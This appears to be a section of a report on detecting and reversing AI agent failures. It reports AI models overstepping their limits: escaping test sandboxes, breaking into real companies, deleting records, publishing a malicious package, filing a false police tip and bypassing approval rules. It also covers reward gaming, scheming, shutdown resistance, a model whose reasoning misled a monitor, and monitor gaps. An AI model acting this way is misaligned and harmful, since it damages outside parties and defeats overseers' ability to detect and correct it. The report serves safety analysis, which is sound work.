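Checking everything afterwards is the fastest policy and does the most harm. The mixed policy does the least harm and takes about a third as long as checking everything in advance, but it requires someone to know beforehand which actions are irreversible.

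### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi base their classification on three conditions for an exact undo: a full record, the authority to restore it, and no outsider involved. A log of every change may provide the record without meeting the other two conditions. The table lists their five classes, with one of the tools they tested for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
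|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Viewing the changes that Git will save next |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify | Saving a new version in Git |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Taking changes out of the next Git save |
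| R4, irreversible | No action is enough | Never act alone | Changing rows in a database |

In the tests, how well an undo worked depended on the circumstances. Undoing a saved Git version restored everything the researchers measured, unless the user was partway through merging two lines of work, in which case Git lost its record of the merge. Removing a newly created table usually restored the database, but removing one kind of table left an empty internal table behind.

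In the last example, the tool for changing rows made each change final at once, so the database's own rollback command couldn't undo it. But when the researchers had saved the old values beforehand, a reverse update restored them. The R4 label therefore assumes that the operator hasn't saved the old values. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator move an action up to R1 if the software confirms that it has saved the earlier state before the action goes ahead. They don't allow this when the action discloses something to outsiders, so a message delivered to an outsider stays irreversible even if the sender can delete it. Patil and colleagues are less strict and count deleting a Slack message as an undo.

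Their registry covers 536 tools that agents can call. It places 333 in R0 (62%), 31 in R1 (6%), 18 in R2 (3%), 39 in R3 (7%) and 115 in R4 (21%). The researchers drafted these labels with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he settled on a rating for, 75 matched the draft, 67 were rated more severe and six less severe. Using the same definitions, the draft had put 34 of the sampled tools in R4, the irreversible class, and Sufi put 65 there. The review was not independent, so it does not establish which set of ratings is right.

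A rule based on these classes would also interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under a version of the rule that requires approval for anything classed R2 or higher. That version would have produced 1,904 approval requests. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who approve requests all day are likely to start approving them unread, much as nurses stop answering alarms when many are false.

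### Later work and the outside world

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments showed that restoring a file can erase other people's work. They compared three ways of removing an agent's edit after a colleague had made a legitimate edit to the same file.

| Recovery method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
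| Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Merge the saved text with the later changes | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and leaves the file alone |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file. They show what each method does, but not how often colleagues' edits get in the way in real offices. In a similar case with a database, the agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and removing the table also erased that row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a test that only compares the restored state with the saved one would count this as a perfect recovery.

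If the shop's customers place 30 orders an hour and the last snapshot is two hours old, restoring the whole table erases the roughly 60 orders placed since then. An engineer can avoid this by restoring only the rows the agent deleted, but has to tell them apart from rows that staff removed on purpose.

Restoring the agent itself has a further limit. Many agent tools save checkpoints so that an interrupted job does not have to start again. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe an agent as a set of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the plan, the files and the running programs. A checkpoint records only some of them. Some tools save the conversation and the progress of the task, others save the project's files, and a few save a whole virtual computer, including its memory. In the general model of Wu and colleagues, a rollback produces a mixture:

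**state after rollback = saved parts as they were at the checkpoint + other parts as they are now or as the tool rebuilds them + the outside world as it is now**

When parts of a system are restored separately, the result may be a combination that never existed before. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files, the task history, or both. If a user restores only the files, the agent's history still describes changes that are no longer in them.

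Even a checkpoint that saves more data cannot undo an agent's actions outside the system. If a shop's agent orders 500 boxes from a supplier and then crashes, an engineer can restore it to a checkpoint from before the order. The supplier will still have the order, but the agent will have no record of it and may place it again. Withdrawing a faulty model version has the same limit, because it does not undo what users have already done on the model's advice.

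### 128 reports of recovery in real use

Hapuarachchi looked for evidence of how recovery features work in practice in 26 coding agents, 12 platforms for long-running agents and 12 research systems. Two AI models independently graded eight kinds of recovery feature for each system, using public sources up to 9 November 2026, and he checked the final grades against those sources.

All 128 reports of real use concern the coding agents and platforms. Only 19 describe a full recovery, and the results varied with the feature:

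| Feature | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |

The two features that restore an earlier state did worst. None of the 25 reports about logs described an outright failure, perhaps because a log cannot make things worse and a person does the repair.

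These figures are very weak evidence of how often recovery works in general. For 98 of the 128, the only evidence from users is in GitHub issues, public reports that people file with a program's developers, usually because something has gone wrong. If users reported one in 20 failed recoveries and one in 2,000 successful ones, a recovery feature that worked 95% of the time would appear to work in only 16% of reports, close to the 15% that Hapuarachchi found. Hospitals that leave mild complications out of their records look bad at rescue for a similar reason.

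His counting method adds another distortion, because he recorded one outcome for each feature of each system, however many people used it. A popular tool whose users have undone thousands of edits without trouble therefore counts no more than an obscure one with a single complaint. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public records, usefully separates real losses from demonstrations by researchers, but public records of any kind will also miss most of the mistakes that someone quietly reversed.

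The reports are better evidence of how recovery goes wrong. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work too, as in the file experiment. In Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. Other users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before they could resume a session, or found that it had resumed without their settings. Approval also failed when a Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stuck package installation and the agent went on to delete files in the user's home folders.

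None of the 38 coding agents and platforms offers a way to compensate for what an agent has done outside them, such as by cancelling an order it placed. Two clean up only their own half-finished records. Compensation has been tested on benchmarks in three of the 12 research systems, but for 11 of the 12, Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone running them in practice. Developers rely instead on approval, isolation and local undo.

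### Measuring recovery separately from ability

A proper recovery rate has to include the successes. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured one in simulated services, with tasks such as renewing a subscription, transferring money and changing the structure of a database. They ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. Their main measure is:

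**conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded / pairs in which the normal run succeeded**

Each faulty run is paired with a normal run so that an agent that cannot do the task at all is not mistaken for one that recovers badly. In the main study, which used two small Llama models, the agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (84%). They also completed the paired faulty run in 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, a conditional recovery rate of 47%.

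The fault in this study was a lost confirmation. A payment goes through, but the connection drops before the agent hears of it. From the agent's side, this looks the same as a payment that never happened. The researchers compared three methods:

- **Plain retry** repeats the call up to three times.
- **Labelled retry** does the same but attaches an identical label to each attempt, so that a server can recognise a repeat, if its designers have provided for that.
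- **A local journal** records what the agent has sent, but cannot check what happened at the other end.

With plain retry, the Llama models recovered 43% of the time. Newer commercial models did worse on the same 12 tasks:

| Model | Normal runs completed | Recovery with plain retry | Recovery with labelled retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 21% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 22% | 33% |

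The estimates are imprecise because there were only 12 tasks, even though each was run many times. The confidence interval for Gemini's 21% runs from 3% to 44%, and chance could explain the advantage of labelled retry after correction for multiple comparisons. The figures also reflect the retry rule as much as the models, since the rule repeats the call after any error.

Plain retry caused a duplicate action in 58% of the trials with the two commercial models. At that rate, if the shop's agent made 1,000 payments a day and lost the confirmation for one of them, it would make about four double charges a week.

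The timing of the fault mattered more than the choice between the three methods. Sah and colleagues ran the two commercial models on four tasks in which a fault could occur before the action changed anything, halfway through it, or after it had taken effect. They added a fourth method, which checks whether the action went through before repeating it.

| Method | Fault before the action | Fault halfway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
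|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Labelled retry | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a call has had no effect yet, repeating it is safe and sufficient. If the confirmation was lost, the agent mainly needs to find out what happened, so checking helps a great deal. A half-finished action is the hardest case. The checking method recovered from it in only one of the four tasks, a switch to a new version of a cloud service. In a task that used Git, the agent could not reverse the action because a leftover lock file blocked further commands and it had no approved way to remove the file. In a storage task, the check could not detect the half-uploaded file.

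The largest improvement came when the researchers made all 12 simulated services recognise and ignore repeated calls. After a lost confirmation, the commercial models' recovery rate with labelled retry rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicate actions. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the run had broken down before the model called any tool. A firm that runs agents can therefore gain more from asking its payment provider whether it supports such labels than from switching to a more capable model. It won't get the same benefit from services it can't change.

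### Matching the monitoring to the action

Both undo and retry depend on a person or program noticing the failure, and monitoring every agent closely can cost about as much as running it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, released in September 2025, proposes concentrating monitoring on the agents and actions that need it most. Its authors come from universities, research groups and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. In the paper, real-time detection means software that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or calls a person. The paper uses three factors to determine how much of this monitoring an agent should have.

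| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Changing critical code, using financial data | Scheduling, summarising |
| Reversibility | Making payments, deleting data, sending messages | Working in a test environment |
| What the agent can reach and do | Choosing and combining tools freely, remembering past sessions | Following fixed steps with set tools |

The loss formula gives the first factor a dollar value. At an error rate of 2%, monitoring that raises the shop's rescue rate by 50 percentage points is worth up to $100 for a task where a failure costs $10,000, but only five cents for a product description that costs $5 to fix.

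The longer an action can be reversed, the slower the monitoring can be. After the PocketOS incident, the hosting company changed its system to delay deletions. If a deleted volume stays recoverable for two days, a check every morning is enough. But if a payment leaves the account at once and nobody can recall it, the monitor has to judge it beforehand, which counts as prevention in the loss formula. The entry for deleting data therefore describes an operator without a protected backup, since an operator with one can use slower and cheaper monitoring.

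The third factor depends on how a firm sets the agent up. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on the set-up as well as on the model. In one case, Amazon's agent Kiro had to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's high-level access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The task sounded routine, so a firm that chose which agents to monitor by their tasks alone would have overlooked this one.

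Srikumar, the Partnership on AI report's lead author, argues that restrictions on agents only work against failures that someone has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. This argument is close to Wildavsky's case for resilience. It holds best for alarms based on results, such as a sudden drop in the number of orders, because a monitor that looks for known kinds of bad behaviour also depends on prediction. Both kinds of monitoring need records, but Partnership on AI found in a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that the software firms use to build agents does not consistently produce them. Without a record of what the agent changed, an engineer may know that something is wrong but not what to undo.

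## AI models that acted on real systems during tests

Logs only help if someone reads them. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The company's logs contained the evidence, but in one case nobody found it for at least six months.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack, often by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents.

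Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

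The consequences varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered.
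- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped of its own accord when it realised that the company was real.

The search had missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, together with the results of a much wider search of 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

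The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched only some high-risk tests in real time and generally checked just a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works for common faults but often misses rare ones. A random check of 5% of runs would have only a 19% chance of including any of the four in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The evidence was in the logs, much as abnormal readings were in the charts of Australian patients for whom nobody called the emergency team.

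### The false tip in Philadelphia

In another test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, one page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about one of the murders. The tip went into the site's records marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

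Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, citing TechCrunch. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). They found the submission in their records and said publicly that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

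The tip seems to have done little harm, but not because of anything Anthropic did. If it had been convincing enough to pass the spam check, detectives might have spent weeks on it, and a correction in October would have come too late to save them that time. Marking the tip as spam limited the damage but did not help anyone find the cause, because the site had no reason to connect it with an AI company. If Claude had identified itself on the form and given a contact address, the recipients could have complained within days.

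Anthropic described this case and others on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Fortune mentions another in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

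### Where the time went

| Incident | Event | Anthropic found it | Those affected told | Made public | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| The three incidents disclosed in July | April or later | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | After mid-September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 days |

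The failure was in recognising the incidents. Anthropic wrote to the organisations within three days of learning about the three July incidents, although one had still not responded when Anthropic published its report. In the Philadelphia case, if "more than two months" is right, reporting took at most 19 of the 81 days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

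Most of the direct harm happened during the runs, so finding the incidents after one month instead of three would not have prevented it. Protecting the systems that installed the malicious package would have required someone to act within minutes. The package was installed 15 times in an hour, so at an even rate, removing it after ten minutes would have prevented roughly 12 of those installations. The repository's own security software removed the package. At the same rate, it would have been installed about 2,500 times in a week, though many of the early installations may have come from automatic scanners that would not have kept installing it.

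An organisation won't know to change a stolen password until it learns of the theft, so late notice could have let the harm grow for months after the model had finished.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster to an incident of its own, containing it within about an hour of discovery. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access.

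AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and one developer refused malicious code that an agent had proposed. The hour measures response time, not how long the agents were active before anyone noticed. AISI evidently saw detection as the weaker part, since it then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and began building real-time monitoring.

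### What Anthropic could and could not reverse

Anthropic had carried out a successful rescue earlier in the year. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks. The rescue met all of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for an exact undo, because the company had a full record, controlled the model and had not yet released it.

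After the break-ins, however, Anthropic had no right to restore another company's deleted records, and nobody can make stolen data secret again. It could tell the victims and help them repair their systems, and in July it said it was doing so. An AI developer with excellent rescue capacity inside its own data centre can have almost none outside it.

That is a good argument for the preventive measure Anthropic took next, which was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). If isolation stops 95% of harmful actions on outside systems, a rescue programme that had been reversing almost none of them would have to catch and reverse 95% to do as much good. Isolation also protects people the developer might never be able to contact.

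Testing a model on a closed copy of the web has a drawback, since the model may behave differently on the live web. For some tests this drawback should be small. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have practised filling in forms on saved copies of web pages, where pressing "submit" sends nothing to anyone.

Isolation can also fail, as it did when Irregular's test machines turned out to have internet access. Anthropic responded to the July incidents by adding a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. The classifier is another preventive measure, because it blocks the action before it runs. It then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to state which targets are allowed, and to make sure that the task has a solution, because a model that faces an impossible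 task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the three July incidents to see which would have caught them:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of three |
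| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two |

The last result is the most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor too. The model's mistaken reasoning caused both the harm and the failure to detect it, so the two defences failed together in the worst of the three incidents. A monitor that checked only whether traffic was leaving the test network would not have relied on the model's statements. The good results in the table are also somewhat inflated, because Anthropic knew by then what kind of behaviour it was looking for.

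Better training has lowered the error rate, but not enough to make isolation unnecessary. In a simulated test that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Before taking such an action, the newer models always said they thought the environment was simulated, which was true, so their rate on real systems could be quite different.

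### What incident databases leave out

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database record reported harms, mostly from news coverage. Researchers can use them to learn how AI systems fail, but not to calculate the error rate, because nobody knows how many times people used those systems without trouble. They also cannot calculate the rescue rate from these collections, because a failure that someone caught and reversed seldom makes the news.

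Two imaginary agents with the same public record show how much this can hide:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 20 |
| Failures rescued | 990 | 10 |
| Harmful incidents in the database | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate (p) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rescue rate (r) | 99% | 50% |

Agent B does a hundred times as much harm per task as Agent A, but the database would list ten incidents for each.

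Trends in such data are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins within six weeks, although the first had happened in January. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in break-ins in the summer of 2026, but only because the company had started looking for them.

A developer that searches its own logs can at least count the runs, but the rate depends heavily on which runs it counts. In Anthropic's first search, the rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the second, it was seven in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. In AISI's challenge, where the models had internet access and a reason to use it, the rate was one in 12. The AISI figure is probably the most relevant for predicting what a model will do when a test is badly sealed, though it comes from a single challenge.

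All of these counts leave out failures that nobody has found. The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake could help estimate how many were missed. If two independent searches of the same logs find 20 and 15 incidents, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The searches found 25 different incidents between them, so about five remain undiscovered. Anthropic's searches don't allow a reliable estimate because they found very few incidents and both relied on AI review, which could overlook the same incidents twice.

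### Learning from near misses

Aviation has two sources of information that AI mostly lacks. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Airlines also analyse recorded data from ordinary flights, even when nobody noticed anything wrong.

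Voluntary reports explain how a dangerous situation arose and what stopped it, but people choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often such situations occur. Flight data can provide that rate but may not show why a crew acted as it did.

AI developers could combine logs and staff reports in the same way. The logs would provide the number of runs and failures, and the reports would explain how people caught the failures. Suppose a laboratory's monitor blocks or reverses 188 harmful actions in a year and reviewers later discover 12 that got through. If blocked actions count as rescues and no other harmful actions went undetected, the monitor's rescue rate is about 94%. A public database would contain at most the 12 that got through, so it would lack the evidence that the monitor works.

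The research model that stopped its own attack usually continued it when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript. The good outcome may therefore have been luck rather than a success for training. Near misses need careful study because a company that simply recorded this one as good behavior would have learned the wrong lesson.

Sharing incident reports has already worked at least once. Anthropic found its July incidents three days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it had missed the earliest for about three months. If OpenAI had published nothing, the incidents could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

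The main obstacle to reporting near misses is that careful recording makes an organisation look worse, a problem hospitals also face. Aviation deals with this by keeping reports confidential, protecting reporters from penalties and having a body other than the regulator collect the reports. AI developers would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss. The definition would have to be narrower than every blocked command, which would produce too many reports to read, but broader than escapes to the internet, which would be too rare for developers to learn much from.

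### Deadlines that start at discovery

California, New York and the European Union have all set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to public authorities.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |
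| Code of practice under the EU's AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days for those reports.

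All of these deadlines start only when an incident is discovered. For the January break-in, a 72-hour deadline would have started in August, at least six months after the event. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would have brought the report forward by at most 12 days, while searching the logs in February could have brought it forward by half a year. A developer that never reads its logs never triggers a deadline, so strict deadlines on their own give developers a slight incentive not to look for incidents.

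Regulators could correct this by requiring developers to monitor high-risk runs and to report both when an incident happened and when it was discovered. California already asks for the date of the incident. With both dates, a regulator could publish typical detection delays and see whether they were getting shorter.

The reporting thresholds matter as much as the deadlines. California's SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins caused no known injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them, so they probably fell below that threshold. The EU code is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. A false tip that landed in a spam folder would be very unlikely to meet either threshold.

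Under these rules, the report also goes to a government office, not to the company whose records an agent has deleted. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a developer to tell the victims, but often whether they are told depends on the developer's own policy. In a letter from his office, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leadership and report it to the government and the people affected.

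## Failures that cannot be reversed

Anthropic could not restore the records that one of its models had deleted from another company's systems, but it still controlled the model and could run the next test differently. Some failures also destroy the means of correcting later ones, which is how NASA lost a working spacecraft on Mars.

### The Viking 1 lander

Viking 1 landed in July 1976 for a planned mission of 90 days. More than six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data about once a week, but by January 1982 three of its four batteries were losing capacity. After consulting battery experts, engineers decided to discharge the batteries to a set voltage rather than for a set time. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the engineers sent the new commands on 19 November 1982. The commands overwrote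 the antenna-pointing data in the computer's memory, so the antenna turned away from Earth, and nobody has heard from the lander since.

The lander had two radio receivers, but one had already failed, and the other could receive signals only through that antenna. As a backup, engineers had programmed the lander in January 1982 to start transmitting on its own if about two months passed without a command from Earth. This would have covered a failure of the last receiver, but the backup used the same antenna, so the error disabled it too.

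The controllers noticed the silence immediately. They first suspected a tripped battery switch, and took about a week to find the real cause. Then they worked out where the antenna was probably pointing and sent commands with a powerful transmitter, hoping the antenna would pick up enough of the signal from the side. Several early attempts were useless because the controllers had left out a required sequence. On one day in February 1983 they sent 312 commands. Mudgway dates the end of the effort to March. In April JPL, which ran the mission for NASA, announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it probably could not restore contact. In the loss formula, this failure has perfect detection and zero reversal.

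NASA's mission page dates the faulty command to 11 November, but that was probably the day of the lander's last successful transmission.

Engineers had used their ability to send new commands to recondition the batteries and add the backup, but any update could also break that ability. Network engineers guard against this by setting a router to return to its old configuration unless someone confirms the new one within a few minutes. An engineer who accidentally cuts off their own access then only has to wait for the router to revert. Viking's backup tried to transmit again but did not restore the old pointing data. An AI developer could use the router method whenever it changes its monitoring or shutdown systems, provided that the model cannot send the confirmation itself.

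### The one-try argument

NASA could send other landers to Mars after it lost Viking 1. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considered disasters after which nobody could try again. He called a risk endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple their lives for good. By this definition, even a world war with conventional weapons is endurable for humanity as a whole. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

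People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but Bostrom argued that they cannot manage existential risks this way. His examples of such risks included a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about this danger for about two decades, developed the argument in an essay of 2026, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. It has four steps:

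1. **Some failures end the chance to correct them.** France spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, faster than the French command had thought possible. France could not go back and extend the line.
2. **A means of repair can itself fail.** Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, although he has the antenna pointing at the orbiter, which NASA had switched off two years earlier. Radio updates made the lander easier to fix but did not bring it within reach of a technician.
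3. **A project can be beyond recovery even if most of the errors in it are not.** A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to run out of money.
4. **Superintelligence is a project of this kind.** If it goes badly enough wrong, nobody will be left to try again.

A high rescue rate can be misleading when some failures cannot be reversed. Suppose a system has 1,000 failures a year and its operators rescue 99.9% of them, leaving one unrescued. If each unrescued failure has a 1% chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

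These steps establish that there is only one try, but not how likely it is to fail. Engineers sometimes succeed the first time, as Byrnes's former colleagues did with their sensors for a solar probe. Yudkowsky therefore also needs the premise that making a superintelligence safe is extremely hard with present knowledge.

Yudkowsky supports this with another lost spacecraft, the Mars Observer. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but it still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that AI developers understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood the probe's fuel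 lines.

### How much earlier failures can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first in which failure would be irreversible, but he denies that they can learn nothing before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study how an AI might come to deceive its developers. He expects AI to become more capable gradually, so safety methods would not have to survive one enormous jump. He also expects AI to speed up safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

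Christiano is less hopeful about institutions. A company can probably build a profitable product without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force it to find a solution in time.

Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, takes a similar view in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how much time is available, how well developers use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky lists ways such work could fail but doesn't engage with the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

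Yudkowsky answers that people will learn something from weaker AIs, but not enough. An experiment that people can survive has to use an AI that cannot kill everyone, and one that can kill everyone differs for that reason alone. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

Both sides could be right about the point they emphasise. Suppose that without any preparation the first superintelligence would have a 90% chance of ending in disaster, and that work on weaker systems removes four-fifths of this risk. Preparation would then have done a great deal of good, but the remaining 18% risk would still be far too high for an attempt that nobody can repeat. If the lessons transferred badly and removed only a fifth of the risk, 72% would remain.

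Yudkowsky's essay gives no estimate of how well the lessons transfer, as several commenters noted, and nobody has measured it. In current models, Kutasov and colleagues found training that carried over to very different situations, but Lindsey reports that most alignment training does not.

Another commenter separates the two words in "first critical". A try is a first to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and it is critical if failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests make a try less of a first, while monitoring and redundancy can make it less critical by containing the failure. So rescue can help even under the one-try argument, as long as it works before the AI can disable it.

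The same commenter expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If there were two, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%.

### When a system hides its failures

If the shop's agent accidentally misreads a request, it will delete the wrong orders whether or not an engineer is watching. But an AI with a goal that its developers would want to correct has a reason to behave well while they are watching, and to act on the goal only when they are unlikely to notice or can no longer stop it. Its failures would then occur mostly where detection is weakest, and they would tend to be the most harmful ones, since the AI would gain little from hiding a trivial mistake.

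A high average detection rate can therefore prevent little of the harm. Suppose 990 of a system's 1,000 failures are accidents that do one unit of harm each, and the other 10 are failures the system conceals, which do 1,000 units each. Monitors catch 95% of the accidents and 10% of the concealed failures. That is 94% of all failures, but even if engineers fully reverse every failure the monitors catch, they prevent only 18% of the harm.

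Concealment also makes tests less informative. If a system completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate in real use is probably below 0.3%, but only if it behaves the same way there as in tests. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the problem to spacecraft software with a hidden setting that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard.

There are early signs of such behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which models schemed against their developers, pretended to be aligned or resisted being shut down. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins, so reading the logs was enough to discover them. That might not be enough with a system that could predict that people would read its logs.

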